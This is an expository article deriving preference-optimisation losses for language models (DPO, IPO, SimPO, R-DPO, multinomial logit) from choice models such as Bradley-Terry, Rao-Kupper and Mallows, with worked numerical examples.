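# Multinomial logit and Mallows ranking models as likelihoods for preference optimisation of language models

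## How does a model of human choice become a training loss?

Preference optimisation methods adjust a language model towards the responses that people prefer. To collect the data, someone reads two or more responses to the same prompt and records which is best, or puts several in order. Training then changes the model's parameters to fit these records by reducing a loss, a number that falls as the fit improves. A common way to get a loss is to start from a choice model, which is a formula for the probability that a person picks a given response from those shown.

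Choice models are much older than language models. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) trace them to research on how people tell perceptual stimuli apart and choose between modes of city transport. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual one in language-model training, covers choices between two responses, while the multinomial logit and the Mallows family of ranking models cover larger sets. All three become losses in much the same way, which is easiest to see with two responses.

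### Comparisons, rewards and a penalty

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical record. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person comparing the two answers preferred GPT-4's. The record consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "wins" and "loses"). It doesn't include grades or show how much better the preferred response was. Such data are popular because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct text to copy.

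The language model is treated as a *policy*, $\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the probability that the model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a fixed copy of the model as it was at the start of training. Normally, this model has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers.

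Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses the comparisons in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final output layer with one that produces a score. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable.

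Left to itself, the second stage goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate, and as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that chases its scores may drift far from the starting model and exploit the estimate's weaknesses instead of improving. So the objective includes a penalty for distance from the reference policy. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

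The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that without this penalty the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

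### Reading a reward off the policy

This objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before 2023. Define a new distribution by taking the reference policy and reweighting each response by the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

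$Z(x)$ is there to make the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term does not involve $\pi$, so the optimum depends only on the KL term. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Economists also use this formula. Zeng and colleagues point out that it describes a decision-maker who maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving a default habit.

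The policy cannot be computed from the formula because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues report for Llama 3, there are more than 16 billion responses just two tokens long.

Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

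Any reward function is thus a log-ratio of two policies plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio is easy to compute because it needs only the probabilities that the two policies give to one known response. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ in training, with parameters $\theta$, the *implicit reward* of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

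The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ remains, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. Subtract the reward of one response from that of another and it disappears:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

For example, suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with implicit rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the policy gives A about 7.4 times the probability that the reference policy gives it, B about 2.7 times, and C the same probability. The added probability comes from responses other than these three. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the same implicit reward for A requires a factor of about 22,000, so a low $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from the reference policy for the same reward. Now suppose $\beta\log Z(x)$ is 3, which makes the full rewards 4, 3.5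 and 3. This term can't be computed in practice, but it isn't needed because it adds the same amount to every reward, so A still leads B by 0.5 and C by 1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping the constant loses nothing. If two reward functions differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, they produce the same optimal policy and the same choice probabilities under Bradley-Terry. Each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is a pure log-ratio, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability.

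### From Bradley-Terry to the DPO loss

What remains is to connect rewards with the records. Call the responses that a person sees together the *choice set*. Here it has two members, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each choice as

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, with a difference of zero giving one half. In the example, people choose A over C with probability 0.73. They choose A over B with probability 0.62, and B over C with the same probability, because the gap is 0.5 both times. Since the probabilities depend only on differences, Liu and colleagues stress that one cannot estimate the absolute level of a reward from pairwise data, however many comparisons one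 collects.

The *likelihood* of a set of records is the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made. Maximum likelihood means picking the parameters that maximise this probability. For independent records the likelihood is a product, so it is convenient to take its logarithm, which is a sum. The training loss is the negative of this sum, so minimising the loss maximises the likelihood.

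In RLHF this loss trains the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, applies it to the policy itself, in three steps:

1. Write the Bradley-Terry probability in terms of the unknown true reward.
2. Replace each reward by its log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The constant appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels.
3. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimal policy stood, and average the negative log-probability over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

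The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward defined above, $\beta$ times the log of the policy's probability over the reference policy's. The difference inside the large brackets is the *margin*, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. There is no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to write anything during training.

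If someone preferred A to C, the margin is 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If they had preferred C, the margin would be −1 and the loss 1.31. A gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, in proportion to the weight $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. This weight is 0.27 when A is preferred and 0.73 when C is preferred, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

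The margin that minimises the loss also depends on how much people disagree. If eight people out of ten prefer A to C, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 4$, about 1.39, where Bradley-Terry predicts an 80% share for A. Training on that pair alone would widen the margin from 1 to 1.39 and then stop. If all ten prefer A, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so there is no stopping point.

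DPO and RLHF share an optimum in theory, but the DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, which is one reason to be careful with the claim that they solve the same problem. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case from earlier work in which the reference policy splits its probability equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and gives none to $y_3$, and the only record prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. A policy that gives 30% to $y_1$, nothing to $y_2$ and 70% to $y_3$ achieves the lowest possible DPO loss, though nobody has judged $y_3$. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because its penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never writes. The set of DPO solutions therefore contains the RLHF solutions and others.

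How much the coverage problem hurts performance in practice is unclear. In one comparison that Zeng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's dialogue responses in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. In Rafailov and colleagues' comparison of summaries, human judges preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. The problem certainly exists, though, and replacing Bradley-Terry with a different choice model does not remove it.

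### The same recipe with other choice models

The three steps depend little on having two responses or on the logistic function. Rafailov and colleagues noted in an appendix that the constant also cancels for full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) turns this observation into a general method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO).

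They start with a translation. In the economics of choice, a shopper in some context picks an item from an assortment, such as the products on a shelf. For a language model the prompt is the context, each response is an item, and the assortment is the choice set $S$. The person reports something about $S$, which may be the single best response or a top-$k$ ranking, meaning the $k$ best in order with the rest unordered. Write $\mu$ for that report. RCPO then needs two ingredients. One is a choice rule $g$, which gives the probability of each possible report. The other is a reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ that one can read off the policy. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the $N$ records:

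$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log g\big(\mu_i,\,S_i,\,\{r_\theta(x_i,y)\}_{y\in S_i}\big).$$

This is the DPO loss with the sign reversed when $S$ contains two responses, $g$ is the Bradley-Terry rule and $r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward. Changing either the rule or the reward gives a different method. SimPO, a later pairwise method, keeps the Bradley-Terry rule and changes the reward.

A choice rule has to meet two conditions before it can go into the formula. The first is that the prompt and the responses influence the choice only through the rewards. The chance of picking one response may depend on the rewards of all the responses and on how many there are, but not on anything else about them. Such a rule can't express a preference for whichever response comes first on the screen. The condition does allow the dispersion parameter in Mallows models, which measures how much people disagree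 and is not the reward of any response. Tang and Feng's argument that these models qualify takes that parameter as known.

The second condition is that the data can determine the rewards, apart from harmless changes such as adding the same amount to all of them, and that the log-likelihood is simple enough to differentiate at every training step. Many reasonable choice models require too much computation for this. For example, a probability that requires a sum over all orderings of ten responses has 3,628,800 terms, and training would have to recompute it for every record.

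DPO's reward includes a term in $Z(x)$, which cannot be computed, so in effect the choice rule must also give the same answer when every reward in the choice set rises by the same amount. Rules based on the differences between rewards or on their order satisfy this requirement. A rule in which people reject every response below some fixed standard would not, because the $Z(x)$ term would stay in the loss.

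*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss is less closely tied to a choice model than the usual derivation suggests. The paper replaces Bradley-Terry with a much broader theory of choice, which among other things lets people decline to choose. It also replaces the logarithmic loss with the whole class of proper losses, those for which reporting the true probability is always an optimal strategy. Its main theorem is that any valid pairing of reward formula and loss is compatible with any choice model the theory covers. Once someone has chosen $g$ and decided on maximum likelihood, the loss still follows. But because of this compatibility, the success of a model trained with DPO is not much evidence that people choose in the way Bradley and Terry described.

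Tang and Feng sort choice rules into two families. Utility-based models give each response an average utility, which serves as the reward, and add a random shock that represents everything unpredictable about the choice. The person chooses the response with the highest total. Independent shocks from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, produce Bradley-Terry for two responses and the multinomial logit for more. Rank-based models use orderings instead. A Mallows model, for instance, has a central ranking that represents the consensus, and other rankings become less probable the further they are from it. If A's reward in the example rises from 1 to 3 while B's and C's stay the same, the probability of choosing A over B rises from 0.62 to 0.92 under Bradley-Terry. Under a Mallows model with the same dispersion, that probability doesn't change because the order is still A, B, C.

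## Which pairwise methods are instances of this recipe?

Tang and Feng count the pairwise methods DPO, R-DPO, SimPO and AlphaPO as special cases of RCPO. They say all four use the Bradley-Terry rule and differ only in the reward. This is true of DPO and R-DPO, but SimPO and AlphaPO also subtract a constant inside the logistic function, so their likelihoods are no longer Bradley-Terry. Two other pairwise methods, IPO and SLiC-HF, do not use the logistic loss.

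The table sorts the six methods by reward and loss. Here $\lvert y\rvert$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $d$ is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. Developers set the remaining Greek constants by hand. The formulas omit the prompt.

| Method | Reward of a response | Loss on one record |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $-\log\sigma(d)$ |
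| R-DPO | $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\lvert y\rvert$ | $-\log\sigma(d)$ |
| SimPO | $(\beta/\lvert y\rvert)\log\pi$ | $-\log\sigma(d-\gamma)$ |
| AlphaPO | $(\beta/\alpha)\,(1-\pi^{-\alpha/\lvert y\rvert})$ | $-\log\sigma(d-\gamma)$ |
| IPO | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $(d-1/(2\tau))^2$ |
| SLiC-HF | $\log\pi$ | $\max(0,\,\delta-d)$, plus a term for imitating the preferred response |

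### The margin that minimises DPO's loss

Write $m$ for DPO's margin. The gradient of the loss on one record is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The weight $1-\sigma(m)$ is a prediction error: the shortfall from certainty in the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice.

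This weight also determines where training stops. Suppose a share $p$ of judges prefer A to C. Their records push A's margin over C up with strength $1-\sigma(m)$, and the other judges' records push it down with strength $\sigma(m)$. The average push is

$$p\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)-(1-p)\,\sigma(m)=p-\sigma(m),$$

which is zero when $\sigma(m)=p$. The best margin is therefore $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds or *logit* of $p$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that no other function minimises the logistic loss when a predictor can take any value on any pair.

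The margin already contains $\beta$, so dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials shows that the policy's odds between the two responses must equal the reference policy's odds times $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. With $p=0.8$, this factor is 16 at $\beta=0.5$ and about a million at $\beta=0.1$. With $p=0.5$, it is 1, so the best policy keeps the reference policy's odds between two evenly matched responses.

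But DPO cannot set every margin separately, because A's margin over C is the sum of A's margin over B and B's over C. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. Each margin should be 1.39, but if the first two are, the third must be 2.77. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the best compromise predicts 73%, 73% and 87%. The judges' ordering is consistent, and a larger network would not help. Wills and colleagues measure such misfits by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses and squaring the sum. The average of these squares is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

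### When every judge agrees

At $p=1$ the logit is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base their objection to DPO on this case in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. An infinite margin requires the policy to give the rejected response zero probability. Dividing the logit by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so $\beta$, which should keep the policy near the reference policy, has no effect on the optimum.

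Real datasets contain many pairs on which all the judges agree. If one person judges each pair, the observed share is always 0 or 1, whatever the population thinks. Adding judges helps only slowly. When 80% of people prefer A, three judges chosen at random all pick A about half the time. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that would best fit the data. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. They acknowledge that stopping training early limits the damage.

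*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* attributes the problem to the logit. When preferences follow Bradley-Terry, both RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%. The paper's alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the chance of winning, which cannot exceed 1. The IPO loss in the table follows from that objective, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

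Multiplying IPO's log-ratio gap by $\tau$ puts it on the scale of DPO's margin. For a single pair, IPO's optimum is then $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the proportion who prefer the first response. If 80% prefer A to C, the optimum is 0.3 for IPO and 1.39 for DPO. If everyone prefers A, IPO's optimum is still finite, at 0.5. If the reference policy also splits its probability equally between A and C, IPO gives A 51% at $\tau=10$, 62% at $\tau=1$ and over 99% at $\tau=0.1$, so $\tau$ again controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

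IPO's loss is proportional to the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, rather than to a log-likelihood. The forecast sets the chance of winning to $\tfrac12$ plus the scaled gap. This makes the loss similar to the proper losses of Zhou and colleagues, who allow many replacements for the logarithm. However, the linear rule gives probabilities above 1 when the scaled gap exceeds $\tfrac12$, so it is not a choice model over the whole range.

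Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on toy problems, not on language models. In one problem, the policy was a softmax over three actions, and the data contained one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single order. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy had put all its probability on the top action at every $\tau$, while the IPO policy stayed near the uniform reference policy when $\tau$ was large. In later tests on four language-model set-ups, IPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark.

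IPO fixes the infinite margin but still has DPO's coverage problem, because it also constrains only the ratio between two judged responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data leave some responses out, a policy can minimise IPO's loss and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy.

SLiC-HF uses the hinge loss from classification, which is zero once the preferred response's log-probability leads by at least $\delta$. Without the imitation term, the best lead is $\delta$ whether 60% or 95% of judges prefer that response, so the loss discards the size of the majority, which a likelihood would use.

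### Putting length into the reward

R-DPO changes the reward and keeps the logistic rule. Judges slightly prefer longer answers. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO amplified this small difference and produced answers twice as long on average.

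Their remedy subtracts $\lambda\lvert y\rvert$ from the reward in the RLHF objective. Running the solution backwards, as in DPO, then gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\lvert y\rvert+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Length now accounts for part of the judges' preferences, so the policy's margin has to fit only the rest. If A has 100 tokens, C has 40, and $\lambda$ is 0.01, length contributes 0.6 to A's lead. If 80% of judges prefer A, the total gap should still be 1.39, but the policy's own margin needs to be only 0.79.

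If a judge prefers C instead, the length term changes sign along with the other terms. The two choice probabilities still add up to 1, so R-DPO is a Bradley-Terry likelihood with a different reward.

### SimPO

DPO's reward measures how far a response has gained on the reference policy. A response can gain a great deal and remain improbable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked at training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward. In almost half of them, the model gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability per token. Since a model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference policy involved, they proposed using that average as the reward:

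$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the average log-probabilities of A, B and C are −0.5, −0.75 and −1. With $\beta=2$ the rewards are −1, −1.5 and −2, which have the same gaps as in the running example.

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. A's 100 tokens add up to −50 and C's 40 tokens to −40, so C has the higher total even though A's tokens are more probable on average. A model trained on the totals would have to inflate the probability of long preferred responses to offset their length. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.34 with it, and 0.59 for DPO.

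Dropping the reference policy also saves computation. In tests by Meng and colleagues, SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. But the loss no longer keeps the policy near its starting point. They rely instead on a small learning rate and varied data, and they measured a fairly small KL divergence in practice. They concede that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

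The last ingredient is the target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w)-r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

If someone prefers A to C, the reward gap is 1. Setting $\gamma=1$ raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69 and the weight on the record from 0.27 to 0.5, so training widens the gap more strongly than it would under DPO. The name "target" is slightly misleading, since the loss keeps falling after the gap exceeds $\gamma$. If all the records agree, SimPO has no finite best gap either.

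Meng and colleagues recommend values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. As they raised $\gamma$, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger values also lowered the probability of the preferred responses.

That last effect is called *likelihood displacement*, and it also occurs in DPO. These losses depend on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so they can fall while both responses lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse. In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) try to control this by changing the shape of the reward function. Suppose the geometric mean of the token probabilities halves, either from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. SimPO's logarithmic reward falls by $0.69\beta$ in both cases. AlphaPO's reward falls by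 $1.25\beta$ and $5\beta$ respectively with $\alpha=1$, and by $0.4\beta$ and $0.1\beta$ with $\alpha=-1$. SimPO is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero. AlphaPO keeps $\gamma$, so it shares SimPO's difficulty with the likelihood.

### What the target margin does to the likelihood

SimPO's loss is a Bradley-Terry likelihood with a length-normalised reward when $\gamma=0$, but not when $\gamma>0$. If a judge must pick one of two responses, the two choice probabilities must add up to 1, and under SimPO's formula they add up to less than 1 for any $\gamma>0$. For example, with $\gamma=1$ and A's reward 1 higher than C's, A beats C with probability $\sigma(0)=0.50$ and C beats A with probability $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, which sum to 0.62.

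The shortfall arises because $\gamma$ counts against whichever response wins. Gupta and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a constant substitute for the reference term in DPO's loss, $\beta\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big)$, but that term changes sign when the judge prefers the other response. Meng and colleagues compare $\gamma$ to the home advantage that statisticians add to Bradley-Terry models of sport. A home advantage, however, belongs to one particular side, and it raises that side's chance of winning by as much as it lowers the other's.

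There is a choice model that accounts for the missing 0.38. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended Bradley-Terry to allow ties, on the reasoning that a judge who perceives too small a difference will declare none. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the model in terms of a reward gap $d$ and a tie parameter $\nu\ge 1$:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\log\nu),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\log\nu)\,\sigma(-d-\log\nu).$$

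With $\gamma=\log\nu$, the first formula is the probability inside SimPO's loss. SimPO's loss on each record is therefore the negative log-likelihood of a strict win under Rao-Kupper, where the probability left over from the two possible strict wins goes to ties. With the values of $\gamma$ that Meng and colleagues recommend, two equally good responses would tie between 24% and 64% of the time. Chen and colleagues assume that such responses tie half the time, which gives $\nu=3$ and $\gamma\approx1.10$.

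This makes SimPO a maximum-likelihood method only in a qualified sense. Its records contain no ties, so fitting $\gamma$ to them by maximum likelihood would give zero, and developers have to choose $\gamma$ by other means.

Developers also collect the records in a way that leaves out ties. For some of their models, Meng and colleagues generated five responses per prompt, scored them with a ranking model and kept the best and the worst. If close comparisons are dropped before training, a Rao-Kupper likelihood should divide the probability of a win by the probability that there was no tie. SimPO omits this step, and so treats the data as if judges could have declared ties but never did. For example, when 80% of the recorded choices favour A over C and $\gamma$ is 1, the corrected likelihood is highest at a reward gap of 0.97 and the Bradley-Terry likelihood at 1.39, while SimPO's loss is lowest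 at 2.15.

Chen and colleagues include real ties in the loss, using DPO's reward. Training on a tie pulls the margin towards zero, which nothing in SimPO's loss does. They also tried a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Davidson's model keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities at $e^{d}$, as Bradley-Terry does, but Rao-Kupper changes it. With $d=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the ratio is 4.2 under Rao-Kupper and 2.7 under Bradley-Terry.

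In their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two closest in score made a tied pair. When they labelled the higher-scoring translation in each tied pair the winner and trained with ordinary DPO, translation quality fell and the policy stayed closer to the reference policy. Both extended models avoided the loss of quality when the ties were labelled as ties.

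### SimPO and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Meng and colleagues chose SimPO's reward for practical reasons, without deriving it from a reinforcement-learning objective as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply a partial derivation. Replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

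$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)+\beta\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is DPO's formula without the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as before.

The resulting loss uses total log-probabilities, without the division by length and without $\gamma$. Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions. Omitting the division is serious, because removing it did the most harm in Meng and colleagues' tests and took SimPO below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Dividing $\beta$ by each response's length throughout the formula would not restore it, because the $\log Z(x)$ terms would then have different coefficients for responses of different lengths and would no longer cancel.

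Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether the entropy objective works online, where the policy writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and judged the summaries with GPT-4o-mini. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where the KL penalty worked well, every maximum-entropy run soon over-optimised, as the policy exploited the reward model and its summaries got worse. At $10^{-7}$ the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion model never beat its starting point, even at half that rate. The smallest model did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the bonus did not explain its stability.

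They explain the failures by what happens when a policy drifts. The KL penalty pulls it back towards the reference policy, but the entropy bonus does not, and it gives a response a larger reward as the response becomes less probable. When they reversed the bonus's sign, the smallest model stopped over-optimising at $10^{-6}$, which supports the explanation. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed to improve reliably. They had the resources for only one run per configuration, on a single task, so the odd result for the middle-sized model may be chance.

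SimPO itself trains on a fixed set of responses, and these conditions do not apply to it. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and $\gamma$ together partly substitute for the reference policy. In a DPO run on the smallest model, the average reference log-ratio stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could roughly replace it, although a constant cannot vary from pair to pair like the reference term.

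## What does the multinomial logit loss do with more than two responses?

When people choose from three or more responses, the multinomial logit gives each response a share of the choices proportional to the exponential of its reward. Luce derived this formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice. In the 1970s McFadden derived it from random utility, in which people choose the response with the highest sum of reward and random shock. The random-utility derivation also explains how the model handles rankings.

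### From random utility to choice shares

Let a person's utility for response $i$ be $u_i=r_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward and the shocks $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, with $P(\varepsilon\le z)=\exp(-e^{-z})$.

The algebra is easier with $t_i=e^{-u_i}$, which is smallest for the response with the highest utility. For any $t>0$,

$$P(t_i>t)=P(\varepsilon_i<-\log t-r_i)=\exp(-t\,e^{r_i}).$$

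This is an exponential distribution with rate $e^{r_i}$, which describes the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at every moment. The choice therefore works like a race between alarm clocks that ring at random. Clock $i$ rings at rate $e^{r_i}$, and the first to ring is the response the person chooses. Whenever that first ring comes, the chance that it comes from clock $i$ is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

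$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_j}}.$$

In the running example, the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 give rates of 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37. People choose A 50.6% of the time, B 30.7% and C 18.6%. Without B in the choice set, A's share would be 73.1%, as under Bradley-Terry. The odds of A against C are 2.72 to 1 with or without B. This property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is the model's most disputed assumption.

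### The best-of-set loss

To turn the formula into a loss, put the implicit reward in place of $r$. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ term cancels, as it does for pairs. For records that name only the best response, Tang and Feng obtain

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MNL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{\exp \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{\sum_{y\in S}\exp \hat r_\theta(x,y)}.$$

The loss is $-\log 0.506$, or 0.680, if someone chooses A, and 1.680 if they choose C. Choice sets can differ in size between prompts because each record has its own denominator.

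Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives an equivalent form:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\log\!\!\sum_{y\in S\setminus\{y_w\}}\!\!\exp\hat r_\theta(x,y)\Big).$$

The multinomial logit loss is DPO's loss against a single opponent, whose reward is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the rejected responses' rewards. B and C have a combined reward of $\log(1.65+1)=0.974$, so A's reward is only 0.026 higher. With one rejected response, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the loss is exactly DPO's. Each additional rejected response raises the combined reward. Nine rejected responses with a reward of 0 have a combined reward of 2.20, so the chosen response needs a reward of 2.20 to have a probability of one half of being preferred to all of them.

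### What a training step does

The loss on one record is $-\hat r_w+\log\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}$. The derivative of the second term with respect to $\hat r_i$ is $p_i$, the share that the model currently gives to response $i$. Since the gradient of the implicit reward is $\beta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\Big[(1-p_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\sum_{i\ne w}p_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big].$$

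A training step pushes the chosen response up in proportion to one minus its share, and pushes each rejected response down in proportion to its own share. When someone chooses A, the step pushes A up by $0.494\beta$, B down by $0.307\beta$ and C down by $0.186\beta$. B moves more than C because its share is larger. DPO trained on A and C alone would push A up and C down by $0.269\beta$ each and would leave B out.

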